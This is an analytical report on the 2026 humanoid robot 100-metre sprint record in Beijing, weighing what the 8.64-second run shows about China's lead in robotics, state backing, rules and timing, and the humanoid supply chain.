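| Tiangong Ultra | 11.57 | Average over 100 metres | Official time in the final |
| Tiangong Ultra | Over 17 | Peak | Reported by Baptista without a measurement method |
| Honor's Lightning | 11.2 | Average over 100 metres | Competition time of 8.94 seconds |
| Honor's Lightning | 14.5 | Peak | Test before the Games, with no published protocol |
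| Unitree's Superman | 12.66 | Peak | Company statement and video |
| Unitree's H1 | 10.1 | Peak | Timing device on a track, with possible error |
| Noetix's humanoid | 7.14 | Average over 100 metres | Tape measure and video timestamps |

Average speed in competition is the best basis for comparing the robots, because officials timed both over the same distance. By that measure, Tiangong Ultra was about 3 percent faster than Lightning. Its claimed peak speed is at least 17 percent higher than Lightning's, but nobody has shown that the two companies measured peak speed in the same way.

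Unitree was slower at the Games than in its video. One of its humanoids came third in the opening heat in 12.41 seconds, an average of 8.1 metres per second, according to Humanoid.guide's *Tiangong Ultra clocks 9.39 seconds in 100 metre sprint*. The report does not identify the model, so the result does not disprove the claim about Superman.

The jump figures are even harder to compare. Unitree's 2 metres would be directly comparable with Tiangong's 2.88 metres only if Unitree had measured its jump the way officials did at the Games.

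### What another team could copy

Anyone can use the basic training method, because PPO, randomised physics and the use of human motion data are all published. Huang, Wei and their colleagues trained their robots with Nvidia graphics cards and simulation software. American researchers also helped establish the approach. Jonathan Hurst, who co-created the two-legged robot Cassie at Oregon State University, told Scientific American that teams around the world now reproduce it at a fraction of the original cost. Cassie, which has no arms or head, ran 100 metres in 24.73 seconds in 2022.

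Hurst's colleague Alan Fern sees no scientific advance in how the 2026 half-marathon robots learned to run, and credits "good old-fashioned engineering and investment". His assessment probably applies to the sprint too, although he made it four months earlier about a different race.

A finished running program is harder to obtain than the method. Lin and colleagues note that developers often do not release the models behind their running demonstrations. Another team would have to choose its own rewards, match the simulation to its own actuators and test the program on real robots. X-Humanoid had several robots to test and repair between races, a considerable advantage because a failed experiment can break a robot's leg.

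The robot's body is the hardest part to copy from a paper. Huang and colleagues used the same training method on two robots, and the larger one finished in 14 seconds while the smaller one took 22, so the larger robot needed 36 percent less time. Tiangong Ultra improved by 8 percent over its three races through new programs and adjustments to a single model. These are separate experiments, so the percentages do not show exactly how much hardware and software each contributed, but they suggest that good software cannot make up for weak actuators.

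Better software may still make Ultra faster. Guo thinks the robot could approach eight seconds before its hardware becomes the main limit, according to Open Magazine. An eight-second run would require an average speed of about 12.5 metres per second, 8 percent faster than in the final.

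## Can a sprint show that one country is ahead?

The 8.64-second run is direct evidence that a Chinese humanoid can sprint very fast, but it alone cannot establish that China is ahead of other countries, because a race ranks only the robots that enter it. Human sprinting ranks countries fairly because nearly every nation with a fast runner sends that runner to the same championships. The Games do not yet bring together the fastest robots from nearly every country that builds them.

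### Who was in the race

Chinese teams made up almost the whole field at the second World Humanoid Robot Games. CRI's *16 Länder weltweit nehmen an den 2. Weltsportspielen für humanoide Roboter teil* (2026), a German-language article from China's state broadcaster, lists 641 Chinese teams with 1,975 robots. The other 25 teams, from 15 countries, brought 81 robots for the 51 events. The United States, Germany and Japan sent teams, according to ThePrint's *China raises the bar for 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026), and Brazil assembled a national team from five squads that play in RoboCup, the international robot football competition.

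It is unclear which foreign teams, if any, ran the 100 metres. The sprinters named in news reports are Tiangong Ultra, Lightning and a Unitree humanoid, all Chinese, and the five teams in Xinhua's photographs of the large-class final all have Chinese names. Neither Xinhua nor AP mentions a sprinter from Tesla, Figure, Boston Dynamics or Agility Robotics, the best-known American makers. They may still have competed, but Chinese state media would probably have reported a Tiangong Ultra win over any of them.

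In a field like this, Chinese victories are weak evidence of greater skill. Suppose that every team was equally good and that foreign teams entered the sprint in proportion to their share of the Games. The chance of five Chinese finalists would then be:

(641 / 666)⁵ ≈ 0.83

An all-Chinese final was likely even if Chinese teams had no advantage. The winning time is better evidence than the placings because 8.64 seconds is fast regardless of who else competed.

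A team and its robot can also come from different countries. The organising committee's 2025 rulebook allowed teams to buy or rent their robots. In 2026 Germany's B-Human won the medium-size five-a-side football title, and Xinhua's *German humanoid robot soccer team praises development of robots in China* (2026) reports that many teams played with robots from the Chinese company Booster Robotics. B-Human's leader, Thomas Rofer, called Booster's machines "quite reliable" and praised the company's support, so his team was probably among them. If so, the win reflects good German software running on good Chinese hardware, and it doesn't show that Germany leads in humanoids.

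The sprint is better evidence about China than a single winner would be, because two separate Chinese companies beat Bolt's time. Honor's Lightning ran the final in 8.83 seconds and stayed on its feet afterwards, according to Ifeng Tech's *荣耀机器人闪电百米大战跑出8秒83，刷新可靠性上限* (2026), which also promotes Honor's next phone. One very fast robot might be the work of one unusually good laboratory, but it is harder to explain two that way, especially when a phone maker built one of them.

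### How fast are humanoids from other countries?

The best-known speeds from other countries are far lower, though they are old. Honda's ASIMO ran at 9 kilometres per hour, or 2.5 metres per second, in 2011. Boston Dynamics gave the same top speed for its hydraulic Atlas, which it retired in 2024. The American robot Cassie averaged 4.0 metres per second when it ran 100 metres in 24.73 seconds in 2022. Tiangong Ultra's average in the final was nearly three times Cassie's.

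The gap is wide enough to make a Chinese lead in running speed very likely. But it does not show how fast American companies could make their robots run if they tried. A company that wants to sell robots to warehouses has little reason to make them sprint and may never publish their top speed.

The gap also opened very recently. At the 2025 Games, Tiangong Ultra's actual running time was 26.87 seconds, about two seconds slower than Cassie's three years earlier. If one team can cut its time by two thirds in a year, another team with strong motors might be able to make a similar improvement.

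For its Guinness World Record, Cassie also had to start from a standing position and return to one after the run without falling, which the Beijing sprinters did not have to do. Most of the Beijing finalists would have failed that test. But Cassie is little more than a pair of legs, so it could not have entered the Games.

### What the clock measured

An operator started each robot by sending a command after hearing the gun, and the robot then ran autonomously, according to Beijing News's *解码机器人赛跑* (2026). The official time therefore includes the operator's reaction and any delay before the robot responded. Bolt's time also includes his reaction, about 0.15 seconds in Berlin, so the manual start does little to distort the comparison with him.

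Tiangong Ultra beat another robot, Lightning, by 0.08 seconds in the semifinal round and by 0.19 seconds in the final. A quicker operator, or a shorter delay between the command and the first step, could account for much of either margin, but not for the 0.94 seconds between Tiangong Ultra and Bolt.

The start rules may also be looser than in human athletics, where officials treat a reaction faster than a tenth of a second as a false start. The 2025 rulebook set a two-second penalty for a robot that lifted a foot before the gun, but it listed no minimum reaction time. Because a robot takes a moment to respond, an operator who correctly guessed when the gun would fire could have sent the start command just before it without the robot breaking the rule. There is no sign that anyone did this in 2026, and the organisers may have changed the rule by then.

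Autonomy in the sprint meant following a planned path through a known building. In 2025 most autonomous runners used cameras to follow the white lane lines, and many of them drifted off course. Han Gang, a motion control specialist at X-Humanoid, told Beijing News that in 2026 robots carried a ranging sensor on the head and located themselves to within centimetres on a 3D map of the hall that teams had made beforehand. Lightning instead relied on cameras in the 100 metres, including an extra one at the hip, according to Ifeng Tech's *荣耀机器人“闪电”百米8.94秒再破人类纪录，“元气仔”包揽小型组前四* (2026). Both methods address the difficulty of staying on course at 11 metres per second, but neither has to deal with an obstacle or an unfamiliar place.

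The organisers tried to catch hidden remote control. In a Beijing News commentary, *小螺号｜娇羞跑姿、百米超博尔特背后，我们正在创造机器人的“新国标”* (Luo and Xue, 2026), a reporter filming inside the track says an official checked the wireless hotspot on their equipment. The check made sense because operators needed a radio link anyway to start the robots. Referees prompted the operators over an intercom to stop the robots after the finish line.

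The 2025 rulebook restricted body proportions and banned dangerous energy sources but did not cap a runner's weight, motor power or cost. Honor could therefore lengthen Lightning's legs specially for the Games. Tiangong Ultra is about 1.8 metres tall, according to Kuai Keji's *8.86秒轻松超越博尔特！人形机器人百米竞速再次刷新纪录* (2026), roughly the same as the lengthened Lightning and shorter than Bolt, so height alone does not explain its speed. A race with so few limits on hardware measures the best sprinter a team can build, which may be quite different from the robots it sells.

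The rules on spare machines are less clear. In 2025 each team could enter one robot per event and could not replace it "during the competition", which might mean during one race or through all the rounds. Beijing Municipal Government's *World Humanoid Robot Games Are Coming!* describes the ban as covering "a single event". Teams nevertheless brought backup machines in 2026, and X-Humanoid and Honor each raced through several teams, which gave them more than one chance. The 2025 rules banned battery changes during a race but not repairs between rounds, so the final tested a team's repair crew and spare parts as well as its robot.

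Official times can also include penalties. X-Humanoid's smaller robot, Omni, won the small-class 400 metres in 45.66 seconds, including time added by officials, according to Beijing News's *机器人中短跑一年内全面超越人类* (2026). Nobody has reported a penalty in Tiangong Ultra's 8.64 seconds, and a penalty would mean the robot ran faster than its official time.

The small-class sprint shows how little one race may reveal about which company is better, because the ranking changed within a day even though Honor had not become worse at making robots. On 25 August, Honor's small robot won the heats in 12.02 seconds, and Honor took the first four places. Gao (2026) reports in *北京人形包揽机器人运动会百米决赛冠亚军* that two X-Humanoid teams beat Honor to gold and silver a day later, with a winning time of 11.98 seconds.

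Humanoid.guide warned after the opening heat that nobody should treat the time as equivalent to an athletics record without more detail on timing, starts and robot operation. The Beijing News has since reported some of that detail. The recorded times could still be wrong by enough to change the order of two close finishers, but an error of nearly a second is very unlikely.

### What the critics object to

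Jonathan Hurst, Cassie's co-creator, told AP that the way to judge progress is whether humanoids can work unaided for hours in factories and warehouses and create real economic value. Hurst also co-founded Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids for warehouses, so this standard favours the kind of robot his company sells, but it is still sensible for an industry that promises to supply workers.

Running reveals little about how well a robot can do work such as emptying a dishwasher, according to Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology in Australia. For that job, a robot has to find each object in changing light, choose a grip, judge how hard to squeeze, and plan where to put the object down. Roberts thinks the hardest part is noticing that something has gone wrong, such as a plate slipping, and working out what to do next. He therefore considers the Games'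 work events the true test. Many teams in those events still chose remote control, even though it halved their scores.

Scientific American's *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive* quotes Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor at MIT, who said after the April half-marathon that a robot's performance at one thing "fools us into thinking" it has a human's general competence. A robot that runs 100 metres in under nine seconds may have no program for using its hands, whereas a person that fast could certainly also fold a shirt. The article credits a robot that played tennis against a person and responded to unpredictable shots, which is closer to the adaptability that Brooks finds missing.

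These objections weaken the inference that a robot that runs fast will also be useful. They do not show that other countries are level with China, because an American humanoid may be just as bad at emptying a dishwasher. Someone could accept everything Hurst, Roberts and Brooks say and still believe that China leads, but would need evidence of how well its robots do practical work.

Some earlier criticism is now out of date. After the 2025 Games, The Diplomat's *From Spectacle to Substance* complained that many competitors were remote-controlled and that handlers ran behind the sprinters to keep them upright. In 2026 the sprinters steered themselves and ran too fast for handlers to keep up. The article's other objection still applies, that speed is an odd reason to build a humanoid because wheeled machines are faster than anything on two legs.

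The best defence of racing is that the public sees the failures. ThePrint writes that the contests put robots under pressures that "controlled laboratory demonstrations do not always replicate". Edited videos are even less demanding, since a company can film 50 attempts and publish the best one. In the sprint, Unitree's entry ran well below the company's advertised speeds, and X-Humanoid's newest running program failed on the competition track. Luo and Xue found similar problems in the work events, where static electricity on a table and unfamiliar lighting disrupted robots that had done well in practice.

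The race was held in public, which is a good reason to trust the 8.64 seconds more than a company's video. A public race is much less useful for comparing countries, because it shows only the robots of companies that enter. Spectators saw Chinese robots break apart and catch fire, but they learned nothing about the strengths or weaknesses of robots from companies that didn't enter.

### How far should the record move a reader?

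Suppose, for illustration, that a record like this has a 90 percent chance if China leads in humanoid robotics overall and a 60 percent chance if it does not. Nobody has measured these probabilities. The second figure is high because Chinese teams dominated the field, raced at home and put a lot of effort into sprinting, all of which could produce a record without an overall lead.

The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives:

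new odds = old odds × (0.90 / 0.60) = old odds × 1.5

A reader who initially gave China a 50 percent chance of being ahead had odds of 1. The record raises those odds to 1.5, or a 60 percent chance, which is a modest increase for such a spectacular event.

The result depends mainly on how likely the record would have been without an overall lead:

| Chance of the record if China does not lead | Odds multiplied by | A belief of 30% becomes | A belief of 50% becomes | A belief of 70% becomes |
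|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.06 | 31% | 51% | 71% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 39% | 60% | 78% |
| 30% | 3 | 56% | 75% | 88% |

The top row fits a reader who thinks only Chinese companies were seriously trying to build sprinters. The bottom row would fit a race that the leading American, Japanese and Korean makers had all entered and tried hard to win. The same 8.64 seconds would then be much stronger evidence of a lead, because a country without one would be less likely to produce that time.

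The record is much stronger evidence for the narrower claim that China leads in running speed. If the record had a 95 percent chance of occurring when China has the fastest humanoids and a 10 percent chance otherwise, seeing it would multiply the odds of that claim by 9.5 and raise its probability from 50 percent to about 90 percent.

A reader should not apply the factor of 1.5 again for every new record, because the later records add little evidence about the country as a whole. Once a robot has run 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, it is no surprise when the same model runs 8.86. Shenzhen News's *百米新纪录8.64秒！中国人形机器人再创新纪录* (2026), which uses material from UBTech, a major shareholder in X-Humanoid, reports that Tiangong robots beat human records 34 times during the Games. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 that many times would raise them almost a million-fold.

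### Did earlier demonstrations predict industrial leads?

Honda unveiled ASIMO in 2000, and for years it was probably the most famous humanoid in the world. It climbed stairs, ran and conducted an orchestra. These feats did not lead to Japanese dominance of the humanoid industry. Honda never put ASIMO on general sale and stopped developing it in 2018. When the Fukushima nuclear plant failed in 2011, the first robots to inspect the reactor buildings were American PackBots, small tracked machines made by iRobot.

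Japan was nevertheless a world leader in industrial robots throughout ASIMO's life. Companies such as Fanuc and Yaskawa had been building that position since the 1970s by selling robot arms to factories. ASIMO was a fair sign that Japan had excellent robotics engineers, but it was little help in predicting which of their machines would sell.

The 2015 finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge were much closer to the test the critics want. DARPA, the US military's research agency, designed the contest around a disaster like Fukushima. Robots had to drive a vehicle, open a door, turn a valve, cut through a wall and climb stairs, while human operators guided them over an unreliable connection. Twenty-three teams took part, including strong ones from the United States, Japan, South Korea and Europe.

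South Korea's Team KAIST won the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, completing all eight tasks in under 45 minutes. American teams came second and third, and no team from China finished near the top. Yet by 2026 Chinese companies were making most of the world's humanoids, according to Scientific American. The contest had serious international rivals and practical tasks, but its results did not predict which country would be producing the most robots 11 years later. It compared a few research machines, whereas mass production also depends on cheap parts, investors and buyers.

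Early success did not guarantee a company's survival either. Schaft, a Japanese start-up that Google had already bought, won the challenge's 2013 trials by a wide margin, but Google's parent company closed it in 2018.

DARPA's earlier races for driverless cars, by contrast, led to a commercial service. Stanford University won in 2005 and Carnegie Mellon University in 2007, and Google hired leading members of both teams for the project that became Waymo, the first company to offer the public rides in cars with nobody at the wheel. Those races tested driving, the service Waymo went on to sell, whereas nobody expects to buy sprinting from a humanoid.

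Three cases are too few to show how often demonstrations predict industrial success, and famous cases are not a random sample. China's position in 2026 also differs from Japan's in ASIMO's day, because Honda could end the ASIMO programme by itself. If X-Humanoid gave up sprinting, Honor would still have a robot that can outrun Usain Bolt.

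## What did state backing contribute?

Public bodies planned X-Humanoid, invested in it and gave it tasks for the whole industry, so state backing clearly helped get Tiangong Ultra into the race. It is harder to show that this backing made the robot faster, since a robot from Honor, whose main business is phones, finished only 0.19 seconds behind in the same final.

### X-Humanoid began as a city plan

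In April 2023, Beijing officials published a draft plan for the city's robot industry that proposed a humanoid robot innovation centre, which would then compete for national status. By early November the centre existed as a company. Xinhua's *Beijing Establishes Humanoid Robot Innovation Center* (2023) reports that makers of complete robots, components and large AI models set it up together to build basic hardware and software platforms for the industry, including an open-source operating system.

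Caixin's *Beijing Humanoid Robotics Hub Raises $100 Million in First Funding Round* (2026) lists both private and state-owned founders of X-Humanoid, including Xiaomi, UBTech and the state-owned group Beijing Jingcheng Machinery Electric. UBTech, a Shenzhen humanoid maker listed in Hong Kong, also brought expertise. X-Humanoid's chief executive, Xiong Youjun, was formerly UBTech's chief technology officer. He had also worked on the National 863 Program, a state programme for advanced technology, according to the investment database Preqin. Xinhua's *UBTECH-backed robot triumphs in historic half-marathon* (2025) describes Tiangong Ultra as a joint development of X-Humanoid and UBTech, so the robot's development relied partly on a company that was building humanoids well before Beijing drew up its plan.

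X-Humanoid gained national status in October 2024 and completed its first funding round on 3 February 2026, raising more than 700 million yuan ($100 million). The investors included the Beijing robot industry fund, which a city official had promised when X-Humanoid opened, and E-Town Capital, the state-backed investor in X-Humanoid's home district. Baidu and the industrial internet company Kyland also invested. The investors bought shares, so X-Humanoid does not have to repay the money.

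Before the round closed, Tiangong Ultra had won its half-marathon and the 100 metres at the 2025 Games, in an official 21.50 seconds. Less than seven months after the round closed, it ran the 100 metres in 8.64 seconds. The new money may have helped pay for the spare robots and repair crews at the Games, but Baptista's account of the sprint gives no budget for the project. Baptista and colleagues list X-Humanoid's shareholders without their stakes, so it is unclear whether the state holds a majority. X-Humanoid also keeps its sales figures private. Baptista names universities and research institutes among its customers. Public money funds many of these in China, so the state probably also supports the company as a buyer.

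Some of X-Humanoid's work is for other companies. In January 2026 it opened a pilot production line to help developers turn prototypes into products ready for mass production. Beijing municipal government's *Beijing Welcomes Its First Pilot-Scale Test Platform for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that the line had already produced 1,000 robots, each with more than 1,000 individually tracked parts. Caixin gives its capacity as 2,000 robots a year, with a target of 5,000. X-Humanoid also helped draft China's first national standards for humanoids, according to Beijing municipal government's *China's First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Approved for Development* (2025). Several outside teams raced its Tiangong robots at the Games.

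But X-Humanoid also sells its own robots, at 299,000 to 779,000 yuan on the shopping site JD.com. It therefore competes with some of the companies it is supposed to help, including UBTech, and they may hesitate to bring their best prototypes to its production line.

### How national plans reach a company

The industry ministry issued its guidance on humanoids in the same weeks that X-Humanoid opened. Xinhua's *China aims to build innovation system for humanoid robots by 2025* (2023) lists the main goals as two or three humanoid companies with global influence by 2025 and a secure supply chain by 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Guiding Opinions on the Innovation and Development of Humanoid Robots* lists five tasks, including developing key technologies and finding more uses for the robots.

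Cheung (2025), in *Embodied Intelligence*, sets out the technical problems the ministry wanted solved, including the robot's "brain", which handles perception and decisions, and its "cerebellum", which coordinates the whole body and plans its movements. Sprinting depends mainly on the cerebellum. This kind of guidance provides no funding itself, but local officials and state investors use it to decide which projects to support, so a company benefits if its work fits.

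The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) also invited organisations to take on specific tasks. Under its notice *关于组织开展2023年未来产业创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知* (2023), a lead organisation and up to four partners could apply to work on humanoids or one of three other technologies, and had to promise to finish by a deadline. Each province could nominate up to 15 projects per technology, so a robot company usually needed its local government's support before the ministry would consider its application.

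Embodied AI then rose up the national agenda, entering the government's annual work report in 2025 and the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. In the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy*, the federation's president, Takayuki Ito, describes the plan as the main framework for all other government action. Thousands of plans for particular sectors and regions sit beneath it, and companies get most of their practical help at those lower levels.

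### Announced funds are much larger than known spending on humanoids

The largest published figures are for investment funds, which buy stakes in companies. The national figures below come from Cheung and from *Embodied AI*, a report by MERICS, a German institute that studies China. The two city figures come from Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer's *Embodied AI* (2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

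| Fund or investment | Size | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| National venture capital guidance fund and three regional funds | 1 trillion yuan over 20 years | Robotics and other emerging technologies |
| National AI industry fund | $8.2 billion, or about 60 billion yuan | AI, including its use in machines |
| Beijing's city fund | 100 billion yuan over 15 years | AI and robotics |
| Shanghai's embodied AI fund | 560 million yuan at its first closing | Embodied AI |
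| X-Humanoid's first funding round | Over 700 million yuan | One humanoid company |

Only the last row shows money that a humanoid company has definitely received. The trillion-yuan fund that China's state planner announced in March 2025 included money it hoped to attract from local governments and private investors. Companies in chips, biotechnology and many other fields will also compete for it. Beijing's fund would provide about 6.7 billion yuan a year if it spent evenly, but this also has to cover the city's AI software companies. The Shanghai fund, the only one in the table limited to embodied AI, had raised less at its first closing than X-Humanoid raised by itself.

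Subsidies are another form of state backing, and the published figures are usually maximums. According to Cheung, Jiangsu province offers up to 30 million yuan to a robotics innovation centre, Guangdong up to 100 million for an approved special project, and the city of Suzhou up to 200 million for a research institution. MERICS reports that some local governments cover up to 30 percent of a project's costs. Companies generally have to apply and qualify, and the maximums do not show how many succeed.

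Some subsidies go to buyers instead. Jiangsu takes 15 percent off the price of a humanoid, up to 1,500 yuan, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Robotics Pioneers Pivot to Embodied AI as First-Half Revenues Surge* (2026). For the cheapest Tiangong robot on JD.com, the discount would be half a percent of the price. The discount might persuade a family to buy a small companion robot, but it would make almost no difference to a laboratory or factory that wants a full-size humanoid.

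Local governments have been moving from subsidizing robot companies to buying shares in them, because new national rules against wasteful competition made it harder to attract companies with tax rebates and cheap land. Rui (2026) describes this shift in *China's Humanoid Robots Aren't Ready*, an account of visits to robot companies in four Chinese cities that April. Officials are expected not to lose the public money they invest, and Rui found that this pushes companies to look for sales early, sometimes before the technology is ready.

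### The state as a customer

Public buyers placed several of the largest early orders. In July 2025 the state-owned telecoms company China Mobile awarded contracts for 124 million yuan of humanoids, then the largest such order in the country, according to Dou's *China Mobile Awards Record USD17 Million Robot Tender to AgiBot and Unitree* (2025). AgiBot, a Shanghai company, won 78 million yuan of the contracts and Unitree 46 million. Tongji University paid Unitree 8.26 million yuan for ten humanoids and their accessories, as TechNode's *Tongji University purchases 10 Unitree humanoid robots for student training* (2025) reports.

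UBTech relied on such orders even more. The South China Morning Post reported a 90-million-yuan purchase by a state-owned car exporter. TechNode's *UBTECH's Walker series humanoid robot orders exceed 630 million yuan in 2025* (2025) describes a 126-million-yuan contract to equip a data collection centre in the southern region of Guangxi. Together, these two contracts equal about a third of the 630 million yuan in orders UBTech had reported for 2025 by October.

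In June 2026 the government made this kind of demand a national policy. The industry ministry and the agency that supervises state-owned enterprises launched a joint programme that requires local governments and state enterprises to test and deploy humanoids before the end of the year (Tian, *From dance to factory floor*, 2026). The target is 10,000 humanoids in commercial use by then (Caixin, *China Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in Commercial Use by End 2026*, 2026). Every province has to find at least 20 priority uses (Xinhua, *China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom*, 2026). With 31 provincial-level governments on the mainland, that makes at least 620, which the two agencies want to narrow down to more than 100 valuable ones (Gasgoo, *Two government agencies move to accelerate humanoid robot development*, 2026).

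The best argument for this policy is that robots need experience in real workplaces to improve, but few customers want to be the first to try them. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, considers it a great strength of the Chinese system that public purchases can create early demand. The risk is that buyers can meet a deployment target with robots that do very little. A state enterprise that has to show a humanoid in its warehouse by December may not care much whether the robot moves boxes more cheaply than a person.

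Companies can use the robots, rooms and data at training centres instead of providing their own. Xinhua reported that more than 70 centres were open at the end of June 2026, with over 40 more planned or under construction. Zhang Haiwei, who founded a robot company in Hangzhou, told Xinhua that training data for a single application could previously cost a company tens of millions of yuan.

In Liuzhou, a car-making city in Guangxi, Rui visited a centre that the city government had funded to produce data for UBTech. The city also owns shares in UBTech through government-linked funds, and it hopes to resell the data to other robot makers. Each task takes 200 to 300 hours of human demonstration, and many of the recorded movements are unusable. When Rui asked whether data from one company's robot would work on another's, the attitude was that someone could solve this later. If nobody does, the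 city may own a large collection of data that only UBTech can use.

Arrangements like Liuzhou's also make it hard to tell how much private demand there is. A city can invest in a robot company and then fund a centre that buys the company's robots. The company records the purchase as revenue, just as it would an order from a private factory.

### Did public money make the robot faster?

Very little of this support relates directly to sprinting. The training centres mostly record manual tasks, whereas humanoids learn to run in simulation. State orders helped UBTech, AgiBot and Unitree to grow, but there is no evidence that they paid for Tiangong Ultra's running program. The most direct link is the public investment in X-Humanoid, and comparing it with the other companies in the race gives a rough test of how much that investment mattered.

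| Company | Origins and backing | Best reported 100-metre time at the 2026 Games |
|---|---|---|
| X-Humanoid | Centre planned by the city and founded in 2023 by state and private companies | 8.64 seconds |
| Honor | Phone maker that Huawei sold in 2020 to a group including a Shenzhen state company | 8.83 seconds |
| Unitree | Start-up founded in 2016 and listed in Shanghai in 2026 | 12.41 seconds |

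Honor's time was about 2 percent slower than X-Humanoid's. The city of Beijing did not create Honor to advance humanoid robotics, and Honor could draw on the money and cooling technology of its phone business. Honor's result is good evidence that a company can build a sprinter almost as fast without being a public innovation centre. It is weaker evidence that a fully private company could do the same, because a state company has been among Honor's owners since Huawei sold it, and China Mobile bought a stake in 2024. Neither invested to support a humanoid, though.

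Unitree is closer to a private success story. Its founder started with 2 million yuan from an early investor, according to ChinaTechNews' *China tech war expands to humanoid robots* (2026), seven years before the ministry's guidance on humanoids. Caixin puts its share sale at 4.2 billion yuan, about six times the size of X-Humanoid's funding round. But Unitree is one of the five largest humanoid makers by shipments, and at least four of those have state-linked investors. Unitree's sprinter was also far behind the other two at the Games.

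More public money did not reliably produce faster robots either. The Zhejiang Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, a similar body in eastern China, raised 2.2 billion yuan in the 18 months to January 2026, according to Caixin's digest of its own report. That is three times the size of X-Humanoid's round, yet none of the sprinters named in news reports came from the Zhejiang centre. The centre may have been working on something other than running.

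All of these companies operate in China, so comparing them cannot show what national policy achieved. They could all hire from the same universities and buy from suppliers that the government had supported for a decade. Robohub's *Robotics roadmaps from around the world spotlight of the month* (2026) describes how the ministry's 2021 robot plan paid for research to replace foreign parts, and how a 2023 plan promoted the use of Chinese robots in ten sectors. If these policies made good motors cheaper, Honor benefited too. No country has China's factories and engineers without its industrial policy, so the effect of that policy cannot be properly tested.

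Beijing also hosted the Games, and both X-Humanoid and Honor worked on their robots specially for them. Few customers would pay for a humanoid that runs 100 metres in under nine seconds, so without a public contest neither company would have had much reason to build such a fast robot. Hosting the race may have been the state's most important contribution to the record, and it helped X-Humanoid's main rival just as much.

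State backing therefore probably explains why X-Humanoid existed and could afford to race, but much less of its narrow margin over Honor.

### Has the support produced capability or duplication?

Among outside analysts, Cheung gives the most favourable assessment, writing in August 2025 that China's robot strategy had "already achieved several of its core objectives". The best evidence for this comes from industrial robots. Chinese factories installed more than 276,000 of them in 2023, nearly six times as many as Japan's, and according to Robohub, Chinese makers raised their share of the home market from 30 to 57 percent within a decade. Cheung considers humanoids to be at a much earlier stage. Success with industrial robots makes success with humanoids more plausible, but industrial robots already had buyers with a clear use for them.

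Analysts disagree more about whether local governments are wasting money by copying one another. Cheung describes a "subsidy race" between provinces but also sees them dividing the work. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer found a similar division in 2025, with Beijing favouring chips, Shanghai components, Guangdong and Zhejiang complete humanoids, and Hubei smart vehicles. They warn that provinces could still duplicate one another's projects without more detailed direction from the central government. They also warn that many provinces are already deep in debt.

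Newer evidence suggests duplication. By early 2026 there were centres like X-Humanoid in Chengdu, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Guangdong, according to Caixin. In October, Anhui province opened another, which ChinaTechNews' *Anhui Accelerates Robotics Push With State-Backed Innovation Center* (2026) describes as an open platform for solving technical problems and bringing research to market. X-Humanoid has much the same task. Shared platforms save less money when each province builds its own than when companies across the country use the same one. Anhui went ahead with its centre nearly a year after the state planner warned of a bubble in humanoids, a warning reported in Fortune's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025).

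Duplication can still lead to progress. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer point to electric cars, where competition between provinces wasted enormous sums and left too many factories, but also produced technical advances and a world-leading industry. Rui also saw plenty of waste in 2026 but thought companies were learning from each robot they put to use. MERICS is more worried about the cost, describing companies that use up their money in a price war before the technology is ready for wide sale. The comparison with electric cars is imperfect, because drivers could use early electric cars for the same journeys as petrol ones, while most humanoids cannot yet replace a worker.

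The United States has relied much more on private money. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer found that American interest in embodied AI was mostly confined to companies such as Tesla and Figure. Public support has gone mainly to research. DARPA ran the Robotics Challenge and gave Oregon State University about $1 million to develop Cassie. X-Humanoid's first funding round was about 100 times as large as the Cassie grant, though that money had to support a whole company and its production line.

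Rui observes that American technology investors will often accept years of losses if they believe in a company's growth, while Chinese public investors want sales much sooner. A humanoid company that needs sales now has to sell what its robots already do well, and on Rui's visits that was mostly movement.

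## How much depends on China's supply chain?

China's supply chain largely explains why Chinese humanoids are cheap. It probably also helped Tiangong Ultra run fast, mainly because engineers near good suppliers can quickly replace and redesign broken parts. But Chinese makers still buy some important parts abroad, especially the onboard computers that run large AI models.

### The parts of a humanoid

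The shares of cost in this table come from McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, a study by the consulting firm.

| Part | What it does | Share of parts cost | Some of the makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuators | Move the joints | 40–60% | Tesla and Unitree make their own; Harmonic Drive and Nabtesco (Japan) and Leaderdrive (China) make reducers |
| Sensors | Measure the surroundings, balance and force | 10–20% | RealSense and ATI (US), OnRobot (Denmark) |
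| Computers and control | Run the AI models and coordinate the joints | 10–15% | Nvidia and Qualcomm (US) |
| Frame | Holds the robot together | 5–10% | General metal and plastics suppliers |
| Battery | Supplies the power | 5–10% | CATL (China), LG Energy Solution and Samsung SDI (South Korea), Panasonic (Japan) |

Wiring, cooling and other small items make up the rest. Hands have no separate row because they are mostly small actuators and sensors, but they add many parts. Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and another 50 in its latest hands.

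Actuators affect the price most. Halving their cost would cut the total cost of parts by 20 to 30 percent, while halving the cost of the computers would cut it by only 5 to 7.5 percent.

Each actuator contains a motor. Current in the motor's copper windings creates a magnetic field, which pushes against permanent magnets and makes the motor turn. The strongest common magnets contain neodymium, a rare-earth metal. Ferrite magnets, the usual alternative, contain no rare earths but produce only about a third of the field. A ferrite motor of the same size would therefore need about three times the current to push as hard. Heat rises with the square of the current, so the windings would give off about nine times as much heat.

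A humanoid needs at most a few kilograms of magnets, which cost little compared with the whole robot, but nearly every joint depends on them. McKinsey estimates that China has about 69 percent of the world's rare-earth mining and 90 percent of its magnet processing and refining capacity.

The motor spins too fast and with too little torque to drive a joint directly, so a reducer slows it down. Many robot arms use a strain-wave reducer, also called a harmonic drive. An oval plug turns inside a thin, flexible cup with teeth on the outside and presses them into a rigid ring that has slightly more teeth. If the cup has 100 teeth and the ring 102:

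reduction = 100 / (102 − 100) = 50

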